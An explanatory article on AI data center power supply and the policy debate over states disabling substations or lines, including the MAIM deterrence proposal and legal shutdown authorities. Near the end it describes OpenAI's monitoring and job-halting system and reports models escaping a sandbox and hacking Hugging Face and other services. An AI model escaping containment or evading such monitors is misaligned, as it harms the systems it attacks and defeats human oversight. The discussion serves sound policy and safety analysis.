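# Physically disabling the substations and transmission lines that feed AI data centers

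## How does electricity reach an AI data center, and how could a state cut it off?

An AI data center is a large building or campus full of computer chips that train and run AI models. The chips stop without electricity, and the biggest sites need as much of it as a city. Some proposals for dealing with dangerous AI therefore say that, as a last resort, a state would attack the data center's power supply. It would physically disable substations, where transformers change the voltage and switches direct electricity between lines, or transmission lines, which carry bulk power at high voltage over long distances.

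Only a state could claim to disable this equipment legally, and even a state's claim is open to dispute. A private person who damaged it would commit a serious crime. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Destruction of an energy facility* (2018) sets a prison term of up to 20 years for anyone who knowingly and willfully does more than $100,000 of damage to an energy facility, or any damage that significantly interrupts its operation. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalty. If someone dies as a result, the sentence can be any term of years, or life.

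### From the power plant to the chips

Most generators produce electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. A transformer near the plant then raises it to between 100,000 and 765,000 volts for transmission, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US bulk power system. The higher voltage reduces the power lost as heat. A line with resistance R that carries a current I loses I²R of power as heat. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter.

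Transmission lines meet at substations and form a network called the grid. Besides transformers, a substation holds circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt the current on a line, and relays, which detect faults and trip the breakers. If lightning or a tree causes a short circuit, a relay disconnects the affected section of line within moments, and often reconnects it automatically after a short delay in case the fault has cleared. Protection engineers aim to disconnect as little of the grid as possible. Near towns, other transformers lower the voltage again, and distribution lines carry the power to homes, which in the United States receive it at 120 and 240 volts.

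A large data center skips most of that last stage. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, describes such sites as connecting directly to the transmission system. In the conventional design, a transformer lowers the incoming voltage to roughly 11,000 to 15,000 volts, and the site's own network carries the power through the buildings. More transformers lower the voltage to around 400 volts. In each server rack, a power supply unit then converts the grid's alternating current to direct current at 54 volts, and converters in the servers lower the voltage again for the chips. Backup batteries and generators connect to this on-site network and can keep a site running through a loss of grid supply.

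The design is changing because AI racks are using more power. Meier and colleagues expect that a single rack could need more than 500 kilowatts by 2030, and builders are moving to direct current at 400 or 800 volts inside the data center. As on long-distance lines, a higher voltage lets a conductor of the same size carry more power, 85% more in the 800-volt design proposed by the chip maker Nvidia.

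The boundary between the utility's property and the data center's varies from site to site. Some developers now own the kind of high-voltage equipment that only grid companies used to own. This is new to most of them, according to *Approaches to the design of internal EHV and HV networks* (2026), a study of three large data centers in three countries. Some of the designers followed the principles of the public grid when they added spare capacity, while others distributed it across the site differently. Equipment further up the line usually serves other customers too, so an outage there rarely affects only the data center.

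A few of the largest planned sites may not depend on the grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the biggest proposed AI campuses, which would need several gigawatts, intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply. Other developers plan to combine a grid connection with on-site generation, meaning power plants at the data center that supply it in normal operation. Some of these plans will not be carried out, but losing transmission lines would hardly matter to an off-grid campus.

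### Why the loss of one line seldom turns off the lights

Alternating current flows along every available path from generators to users, and grid operators have no valve to steer it from one line to another. Most electricity also has to be produced at the instant it is used. When a line drops out, the power it carried shifts immediately to the remaining lines. If this overloads one of them and a relay disconnects it, the lines still in service have to carry even more. Engineers call this chain of failures a cascade. The blackout of August 14, 2003 began in Ohio and spread to eastern Canada, New York and New England.

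The main defense against cascades is the N-1 criterion. If a grid has N elements, such as generators, lines and transformers, its operators must run it so that it would stay within safe limits after the unexpected loss of any one of them, including the most important. After each loss, FERC says, operators must bring the system back within normal limits as soon as practical, and within 30 minutes at most, and then to a state in which it could withstand the next-worst single failure. Most areas have a larger margin and can survive two or more losses at once. A utility might want that margin for a densely populated city, or where several lines hang from the same towers and a single lightning strike could take out all of them.

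Grid planners have to apply the same idea years ahead. *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, a binding standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires them to simulate the loss of single generators, lines and transformers and show that the rest of the system stays stable and within its ratings. Planners generally may not meet the test by cutting off customers elsewhere on the grid, and exceptions in the United States are limited to 75 megawatts.

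The N-1 rule protects the grid as a whole and does not guarantee uninterrupted power to each customer. NERC accepts "consequential load loss", meaning that customers who depended on the lost element may lose power. A data center at the end of a single line could therefore lose its grid supply even if every utility involved fully complied with the rule.

This is why the number of feeds matters. The engineering firm Burns & McDonnell describes the simplest connection as a radial tap, a single branch from an existing transmission line to the data center, much like the wire from a street to a house. It costs less, takes less land and is faster to build, but a fault upstream can leave the site without grid power. The alternative is to cut the line in two and bring both ends into the site, so electricity can arrive from either direction. If one side fails, the other can keep the data center running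 if it can carry the full load. Owners have a strong reason to pay for this, since an hour of downtime can cost millions of dollars.

The N-1 rule was written for ordinary failures, which mostly happen one at a time. NERC puts the loss of a whole substation in a separate class of "extreme events", along with hurricanes, wildfires and successful cyberattacks. Planners must simulate the extreme events they expect to have the worst effects. If a simulation shows a cascade, they must consider ways to reduce its likelihood or consequences, but they do not have to build a grid that would withstand the event. Losing one element would therefore probably not cut off a well-connected data center. Larger damage might, but its effects could spread to people who have nothing to do with AI, and there is no guarantee that the grid would contain those effects.

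### How much power is at stake

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The largest one operating in September 2026 had an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, the capacity to supply the computing hardware alone. By November another site had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

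The average US household used 865 kilowatt-hours of grid electricity a month in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (2025). That is an average draw of about 1.18 kilowatts, so 946 megawatts would supply roughly 800,000 homes, and 1,037 megawatts roughly 875,000.

These numbers are rougher than they look. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for the 946-megawatt site means somewhere between about 675 and 1,325 megawatts. They also describe capacity, and a site does not always run at full capacity. On the other hand, they leave out cooling and other overheads. Engineers express these as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

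PUE = total energy used by the facility ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

A PUE of 1 would mean all the electricity went to computing. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of about 1.56, while Google reports 1.09 for its own sites. Epoch AI assumes about 1.2 for peak demand at the largest technology companies' data centers. At that ratio, a site with 1,037 megawatts of IT power would need around 1,240 megawatts from its suppliers at peak.

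Electrical capacity also does not translate directly into AI capability. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of its research, includes a report from the same month that still describes the 946-megawatt site as the world's largest in a comparison of computing capacity. A single site may run many jobs for different users, so cutting its power could stop much work besides the AI project that worried a government.

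Data centers are getting larger, and the biggest that Epoch AI tracks should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A data center this large would cause problems for the grid if it suddenly stopped drawing power. Generators would be producing more than customers use, which raises the frequency of the alternating current above its normal value, 60 cycles a second in North America. Meier and colleagues warn that if several large loads drop off at the same time, the disturbance to frequency and voltage could set off cascading outages. How a government cuts the supply, and how much warning grid operators have, therefore matters to other customers on the grid.

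### Three ways to cut the supply

The gentlest method is a legal order to the company that operates the data center. Its staff can save their work, shut down the machines in a sensible sequence and warn the utility that a large load is about to disconnect. The equipment isn't damaged, and the site can restart when the government lifts the order. This method works only if the company is within the government's jurisdiction and obeys.

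If the company refuses, or if its staff no longer control what happens in the building, the utility can disconnect the site by opening the switches on the lines that feed it. Utilities routinely do something similar when they isolate a line for maintenance. Automatic equipment also disconnects whole groups of customers if the grid's frequency falls dangerously low, to prevent a general collapse. Disconnection requires the utility's cooperation but not the data center's. It doesn't damage the equipment, so the utility can restore power by closing the switches. However, it doesn't stop the site's own generators or batteries from supplying power.

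Physical disabling means cutting the supply by damaging equipment, so that power returns only after repair, replacement or rerouting. It requires no cooperation from the company or the utility, which is why it comes up in discussions of data centers on foreign soil. It is also the hardest of the three methods to reverse. A government can quickly withdraw an order for a company to shut down, but if it damages a substation, it has to wait for repairs, as does everyone else who depended on that substation.

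A cyberattack could fall into either category. An intruder who gained control of a utility's systems and only opened switches would cause a hostile disconnection, while one who used that control to damage machinery would physically disable it. Writers on strategy use "kinetic attack" for an attack that does physical damage, as opposed to a cyberattack.

### Two reasons for doing it

Most discussion of the idea concerns one of two situations. In the first, a government fears that a rival state is close to building an AI that would give it a decisive advantage, or that the rival will lose control of what it builds. The government disables the rival's data centers or threatens to, hoping the threat will be enough. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, is an example. The data centers are in another country,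 their owners want to keep them running, and an attack could start a war.

In the other situation, the adversary is a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The worry is that people might at some point be unable to stop such a system by ordinary means. The data center may well be on the government's own territory, where the company and the utility are both likely to want to help. The government might then be able to shut the data center down without any damage, by giving an order or having a switch opened.

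The two purposes also differ in how long the power has to stay off. A delay of some months could be worthwhile against a rival if it left time for negotiation or let the state that cut the power catch up. A delay is worth much less against a misaligned AI, unless people use it to make sure the same system does not start again when the power comes back.

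## Who has proposed attacking the power supply of AI projects, and would the threat deter anyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known early call for using force against data centers in a 2023 essay for TIME. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that smarter-than-human AI would probably destroy humanity. In the essay, he asked governments to agree on a moratorium on developing the most capable AI systems. If a country outside the agreement violated it, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." David Abecassis quotes this line in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) and points out that it assumes governments can see dangerous progress and interrupt it, and that the interruption would keep anyone from building smarter-than-human systems.

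Yudkowsky's airstrike was meant to enforce an agreement, and its target was the data center itself. The power supply becomes a target in MAIM, the deterrence regime proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals' survival would be at risk if its builder used it to dominate other states or lost control of it, so the three expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try building superintelligence. In its minimal form MAIM needs no treaty, since each state acts for itself.

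The threat can deter only governments that know about it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the case for MAIM to general readers, therefore calls on the United States to state its position on rivals' destabilizing projects.

Readers disagreed about whether MAIM was a forecast or a recommendation. The AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney found the MAIM paper unclear on this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney later concluded, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that it both predicts that states will sabotage each other's projects by default and recommends that they make the resulting standoff as stable as they can. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks.

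### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a ranked list of hostile acts, from the mildest to the most severe. The one in MAIM has five rungs:

- Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival's AI projects are doing.
- Covert sabotage. The attacker quietly degrades a training run, and the rival may not realize that anyone interfered.
- Overt cyberattack. The attacker stops hiding and uses computer networks to disrupt a data center or the "corresponding power plants."
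- Kinetic attack. The attacker physically damages the data center or the power plants.
- Broader hostilities. The conflict spreads to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Cyberattacks and physical attacks on the electricity supply thus appear on separate rungs of the ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary" and put more weight on how easily states can spy on and sabotage each other through computer networks. According to Abecassis, starting low on the ladder gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

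The MAIM chapter names power plants but not substations or transmission lines. Extending the ladder to them is an inference, though other writers have made it too. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, wrote a chapter on preventive attacks for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He lists "electric power generation or transmission" among the things a state might attack to slow a rival's AI. Delaney includes grid connections and grid infrastructure in his list of possible actions, drawn partly from the MAIM paper and partly from his own thinking.

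Disabling substations and transmission lines would serve the same purpose, because a power plant matters to an AI project only for the electricity it delivers, and that electricity has to travel over wires. The original wording, "corresponding power plants," fits best where a campus has on-site generation. For a data center on the public grid, it is an odder choice than substations and lines, because many plants feed the grid at once and the N-1 rule requires operators to cope with the sudden loss of any one of them.

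The position on the ladder carries over less well to substations. A plant built for one data center serves mainly that data center, while a substation often also serves towns, hospitals and factories. Judged by the attacker's aim, damaging a substation would be a kinetic attack on an AI project, but the people left without power could reasonably see it as an attack on their country, the next rung up. A ladder is supposed to keep the two sides from misreading each other, and attacks on shared equipment make a misreading more likely.

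### Building far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to put large AI data centers in remote areas, so that an attack on them would not endanger cities. They call this city avoidance and take the idea from the Cold War, when the superpowers placed missile silos away from major population centers. Delaney offers the same advice to anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race to superintelligence. He adds that the sites should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

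A government that wants to protect its AI projects has a reason to build them near civilians instead of at remote sites. Mueller notes that placing assets near civilians can make a state's threat of retaliation more believable, because a strike on them then looks more likely to lead to escalation. An attack on a remote site would harm fewer civilians, which makes it easier for a rival to consider. To follow the advice to build remotely, a state would have to value the stability of the whole arrangement above its own protection, and it would want its rival to do the same.

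Building data centers far from cities also protects people from explosions better than from blackouts. A remote data center on the grid still shares lines and substations with other customers, some of them far away. Distance would help most if the campus ran on its own generators, because an outage would then affect only the campus.

### Does being sabotaged cost more than stopping?

To deter a rival is to make an action less attractive by threatening a penalty for it. Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. Its ability and its willingness to carry out the threat must both be credible. The penalty must outweigh what the rival would gain, and the rival must respond to incentives. Critics have questioned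 whether MAIM meets most of these conditions.

Within days of the proposal, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observed in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a government that gives in to a MAIM threat loses its AI program, and one that defies the threat and is attacked loses essentially the same thing. A threatened government might as well continue its program and hope to avoid an attack.

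A little algebra shows how serious this is. Let V be the value to a state of completing its project, p the probability that sabotage stops it, and C whatever the sabotage costs the state beyond the project itself, such as wrecked hardware or a wider war. Count giving up as zero. The expected value of carrying on is

(1 − p)V − pC

and the threat deters only if this is negative, which requires

p > V ÷ (V + C)

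If C is zero, p would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so no threat could deter. If V is nine times as large as C, sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time. Real governments don't decide strictly by this calculation, and one that dislikes risk might give up at a lower probability. But V is enormous in the MAIM argument, because the prize is lasting dominance and the alternative may be subjugation.

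Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion using deterrence theory's distinction between denial and punishment. Denial persuades a rival that its project will fail, which means raising p in the formula. Punishment threatens to leave the rival worse off even if the project succeeds. He doubts that sabotage can raise p enough. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that he knows of, players representing the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both sides continue at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which sabotage halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small. To make the threat strong enough, a state would probably have to rely on punishment, which he considers the more dangerous kind of deterrence.

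Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that decides to race. Gradually harsher interference would show that state how worried its rivals were. If the rivals tied their threats to especially risky methods, the state might choose safer ones. Protecting the project against attack would also divert money and effort from research. If the state still refused all talks and inspections, its rivals would have good evidence of hostile intentions and could consider "sober next steps." Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue under this pressure.

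This is a fair defense of a smaller claim than the original paper's, which was that no power would dare to seek a monopoly. Slowing a rival down or steering it toward safer methods falls well short of that. The "sober next steps" presumably mean something harsher than sabotage. If so, the reply accepts Abecassis's point that denial must be backed by punishment.

### Where is the red line?

The paper's clearest candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing this at once. Abecassis thinks a government that waited for this would be reacting at the last possible moment. MAIM permits automated software development, which is very close to automated AI research. A rival could also move from one to the other in steps too small for any single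 one to justify an attack.

Different kinds of AI progress are also hard to separate. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, whatever its developers intended. Developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training by giving it new tools. A foreign government has to judge all this from outside, and if a recursion took only days or weeks, it might have no time to respond. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, but drawing the line there would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

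Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the US power grid. Delaney makes the same point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has defined exactly what a jet would have to do to be shot down, but the uncertainty still restrains Russia.

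They are right that a vague threat can work, but the grid is an awkward example for MAIM because the ladder's overt cyberattack rung includes attacks on power plants. If vague American threats have kept other governments from attacking the grid so far, the same threats should discourage China from doing it to stop an AI project. Wildeford and Delaney had already raised this problem, citing the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war.

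### Retaliation and attribution

MAIM is named after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would survive to strike back. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work and find that most of them are missing or doubtful in AI sabotage. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and its victim can see it coming, knows who fired and can be nearly certain of hitting back. An attacker could disguise AI sabotage as someone else's work, and the sabotage might fail. Even if it succeeded, the damage might not last, because the victim could rebuild the data center or train the model somewhere else.

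Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison with MAD irrelevant, because MAD deters through retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on disabling a project before it becomes dangerous. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. On this view, deterrence doesn't require attribution, because a state that expects its project to be wrecked has a reason to hold back, whoever the attacker might be.

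That answers the objection for the state building the AI, but the other state still has to decide whether to attack, and it will consider the consequences. Mueller observes that no country could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. Attacks small enough for a government to deny may also do less damage, so a potential attacker often has to choose between staying hidden and having much effect. He also doubts that retaliation in kind would frighten a state that is already losing the AI race, because it might gladly sacrifice its own weaker program to destroy the leader's.

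Anonymity protects the attacker from retaliation, but it causes another problem, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to serve as warnings. In the worst case, they write, a rival would learn from the attacks themselves that it had crossed a line. For that to work, the rival has to know who attacked it. If a data center lost power and nobody claimed responsibility, its owners might blame a storm, an equipment fault or the wrong country.

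Another objection is the number of targets. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Attacking the power supply might not solve this problem, because the more data centers an attacker tried to cut off, the more the operation would resemble an attack on the whole country's electricity supply.

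Wildeford and Delaney, writing before the 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf, add that governments treat AI training as a normal activity and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once officials understand what superintelligence could do, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but if norms change only after the first attack, the change would come too late to prevent that attack.

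### Could a government tell when to act?

The most detailed case against MAIM on this point is Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold sees four obstacles to monitoring a rival's progress. First, governments tend to watch chips, data centers and computing power, but a new algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Second, progress can be too quick for spies to follow. Third, it takes place at many companies and sites, which strains intelligence agencies. Fourth, spying can cause a crisis, because a state that watches a rival's progress closely enough to judge it can also steal its secrets.

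Misjudging a rival's progress is dangerous in either direction. In one of Arnold's scenarios, the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is surging ahead and sabotages what turns out to be an ordinary cloud computing project. In another, American agencies miss a breakthrough. If both governments know that such errors are possible, each may want to strike first. The RAND critics feared the same thing and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," a phrase that Mazarr quotes in his later essay.

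Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would frighten governments even if no one had written about MAIM. They propose reducing the danger through communication and verification, such as confirming where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. The threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept such measures. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and needs a believable threat to obtain inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, but he compares that to blackmail and expects states to resist it.

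Hendrycks and Khoja make the stronger argument about where the fear comes from. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also ask whether such a race might tempt states into war, and treat it as a general problem of shifting power. But a doctrine of sabotage gives frightened officials a way to act on weak evidence, which adds to the danger.

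A site's power capacity is poor evidence of a dangerous project because it does not show what the site's chips are computing. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid disabling data centers that only run AI services for consumers, but if those services share a building with a dangerous project, cutting the power would stop both.

Delaney has tried to put a number on the whole argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to become nearly powerless if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI development by at least six months. If that happened too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down and not risk a world war. Multiplying these gives

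0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

or about one chance in four that the MAIM dynamic plays out as its proponents expect. These are one researcher's guesses, and they cover every kind of attack from hacking to nuclear strikes. The odds that attacks on the power supply in particular would do the job must be lower.

### Repairable damage as a warning

Damaging the power supply might seem a sensible middle course. It interrupts the project without destroying chips worth billions of dollars or the model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI model, and the victim can repair the damage. Delaney argues that gradual escalation can show a rival where the limits are and leave time to negotiate, and a repairable outage seems to fit that description.

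Leaving the chips intact also helps in bargaining, because a government that still has them could lose them if it continues. Once the chips are destroyed, it has less reason to hold back and more reason to want revenge.

An attacker can lift a sanction in return for a concession, but it has nothing similar to offer after destroying a transformer, because it does not control the repairs. The victim will restore power as fast as it can, whether or not it intends to slow its AI project, and will probably add protection. Once power is restored, the attacker has to strike again or look as though it was bluffing.

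Repairable damage also deters less under the formula. The chance p of stopping the project is lower because work can resume, and the extra cost C to the project's owner is lower because the hardware survives.

A delay could still matter if it were longer than the leader's head start. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025, so an outage of that length could have let it catch up even if no chips were destroyed. But a state that is only six months behind has less reason to fear domination, and so less reason to attack. A commenter defending MAIM argued beneath their essay that a recursion could turn a short lead in time into a large gap in capability. In that case a well-timed interruption might be very valuable, but Arnold's objections suggest that nobody would know when to cause it.

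The victim also may not regard the attack as mild. Mueller expects the response to depend partly on how destructive and how outrageous an act is. Far more people would notice a blackout than the loss of a data center, and if patients died because of the blackout, their government would come under great pressure to respond. A strike that destroyed chips at an isolated site could harm fewer civilians than damage to a substation that a whole region relied on. In most cases, then, repairable damage looks like the weaker threat. It is a safer signal only if the outage stays confined to the data center and the victim knows who caused it and why.

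### Restraint and resilience

RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives that rely much less on threats to attack AI projects. Mazarr suggests a "Resilient Equilibrium," in which the United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. Each would watch the other closely and invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, so that neither side could gain much from a first strike. Each country would disperse and harden its AI facilities, add redundancy, protect critical infrastructure and prepare society to keep working through disruptions.

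He thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backward. He argues that nuclear peace held because each side knew a first strike would not save it from retaliation, and that a doctrine of routine preventive strikes abandons that protection. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI projects to stay vulnerable because they think vulnerability keeps everyone cautious. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation.

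This reflects a disagreement about how AI will develop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country absolute power. If he is right, a preventive attack would gain little. But if AI that improves itself could give one country a huge lead within months, a promise not to interfere would be hard to keep, especially if a rival seemed to be losing control of its system. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change how governments behave, but he does not expect one.

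Mueller recognizes that a state cannot maximize both its protection and its vulnerability. But he points out that most ways of protecting AI facilities add little offensive power, so they need not alarm a rival. The main obstacle to protection may be domestic, because private companies are reluctant to pay for spare capacity against an attack they do not expect.

Mueller and his colleague David Frelinger have developed the idea into a full strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). It addresses artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defenses against its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to leave leaders with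 as many options as possible once AGI exists, rather than to win the AI race or slow it. A country that could keep its data centers running through an attack, or restore them quickly, would give its rivals less reason to try one.

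## When would a government damage equipment rather than order it switched off?

A government that fears an AI project on its own territory can usually order the developer to stop it or the utility to disconnect the site. Either order is likely to work faster than damaging a substation, and it can be reversed and doesn't cut off power to the neighbors.

Ordering equipment switched off is faster than damaging it. The developer's staff and the utility's operators are already at the controls, so most of the delay is the time officials take to decide, whereas a team sent to damage equipment would also have to plan and travel. Damage is no more effective against backup power, because a site's batteries and generators take over whether someone opened a switch or wrecked a transformer.

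Being able to undo the decision matters most when officials are unsure. Let p be the probability that the AI is really dangerous, L the loss that stopping it would prevent, and C the cost of the stoppage itself. Stopping it is worthwhile if pL is greater than C, which means

p > C ÷ L

Suppose disconnecting a site for a day does harm equal to a thousandth of L. Officials should then order a disconnection if they put the danger above 0.1%. If damaging the equipment does a hundred times as much harm, because a town loses power for weeks, they should wait until they put the danger above 10%. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that both measures would work equally well. But a government that can switch a site off with little harm can justify acting on much weaker evidence, and therefore much earlier.

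### The developer's own halt

The quickest way to stop an AI is to halt its job through the system that manages it, without cutting the power. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how OpenAI's Control Room system works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier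 permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until service returns.

Ordering a data center's operator to stop a job is much more precise than cutting the power. The order can stop one job and leave the others at the same data center running, and it works whether the electricity comes from the grid or from generators.

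The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene, and noticing the problem could take far longer. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but OpenAI uses separate procedures to take its public services offline. The system could not stop a copy of a model running on someone else's computers. A government would also have to trust the company to use the system, and to have built it well enough that a capable misaligned AI could not get around it.

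Such doubts are reasonable, because containment has already failed once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research. In July 2026 some of its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer. Although the company had lost control of what its models did, it could still stop training them without anyone cutting the power.

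### What the Energy Department can order

If a developer would not stop, US officials might turn to section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the main federal power over electricity supply in an emergency. The section, which dates from 1935, applies when the United States is at war or in an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, by a shortage of electricity, facilities, fuel or water, or by "other causes." The Secretary of Energy may then order temporary connections and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy," without notice or a hearing.

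These orders are all for producing electricity or moving it to where people need it, and the section does not mention cutting off a customer. The department's own regulation, *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity* (eCFR, 1981), was still current in August 2026 and defines an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy." A dangerous AI in a region with plenty of power would not fit that definition.

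A government lawyer could still try the argument, because "other causes" is a broad phrase and the wartime trigger does not require a shortage. An order to deliver a region's electricity to everyone except one data center would in effect disconnect it. The argument would be easier to make if an AI had attacked the grid and caused a real shortage. But a court might well reject it, and the utility would have reason to hesitate, because the section protects a company that breaks environmental rules while obeying an order but does not similarly protect it from a lawsuit by a customer who has lost power.

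The Department of Energy has already used section 202(c) on data centers, though for a different purpose. In May 2026 PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, faced unusually hot weather and expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves. The department's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) let PJM direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators, as a last resort before it cut off ordinary customers. The Texas grid operator had received the same authority for a few days in January, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

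These orders would be little use against a dangerous AI. They are meant to leave more electricity for everyone else, and a data center that obeys one stops drawing power from the grid but keeps computing on its own generators. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), which covers the year up to mid-November, lists many orders of this kind and many others that keep aging power plants available, but none to stop an AI system.

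Grid operators can physically cut customers off. A binding NERC standard, which the May order cites, requires their emergency plans to include manual load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid. Cutting power in an AI emergency would require the same switches, but the operators' authority to use them comes from rules about keeping the grid stable.

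### What Texas can order

Texas has gone further in making large customers easy to disconnect. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) applies to the area served by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid. The law's standards for large customers cover new or expanded connections that bring a site's total demand above 75 megawatts, unless regulators set a lower threshold.

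The first of its two relevant provisions covers large customers whose backup generators can supply at least half of their demand. In an energy emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may direct the utility to make these customers either run their generators or reduce their demand. As with the federal orders, a data center that switched to its generators could keep its chips running.

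The other provision comes closer to an off switch. Utilities must develop a way to curtail each customer that connects at transmission voltage, and must install any equipment this requires before the customer connects. They can use this method during "firm load shed," when the grid is so short of power that operators cut off customers who normally have a right to uninterrupted service. The utility must coordinate with the customer as far as feasible. The requirement covers only customers connected after December 31, 2025, and exempts certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities.

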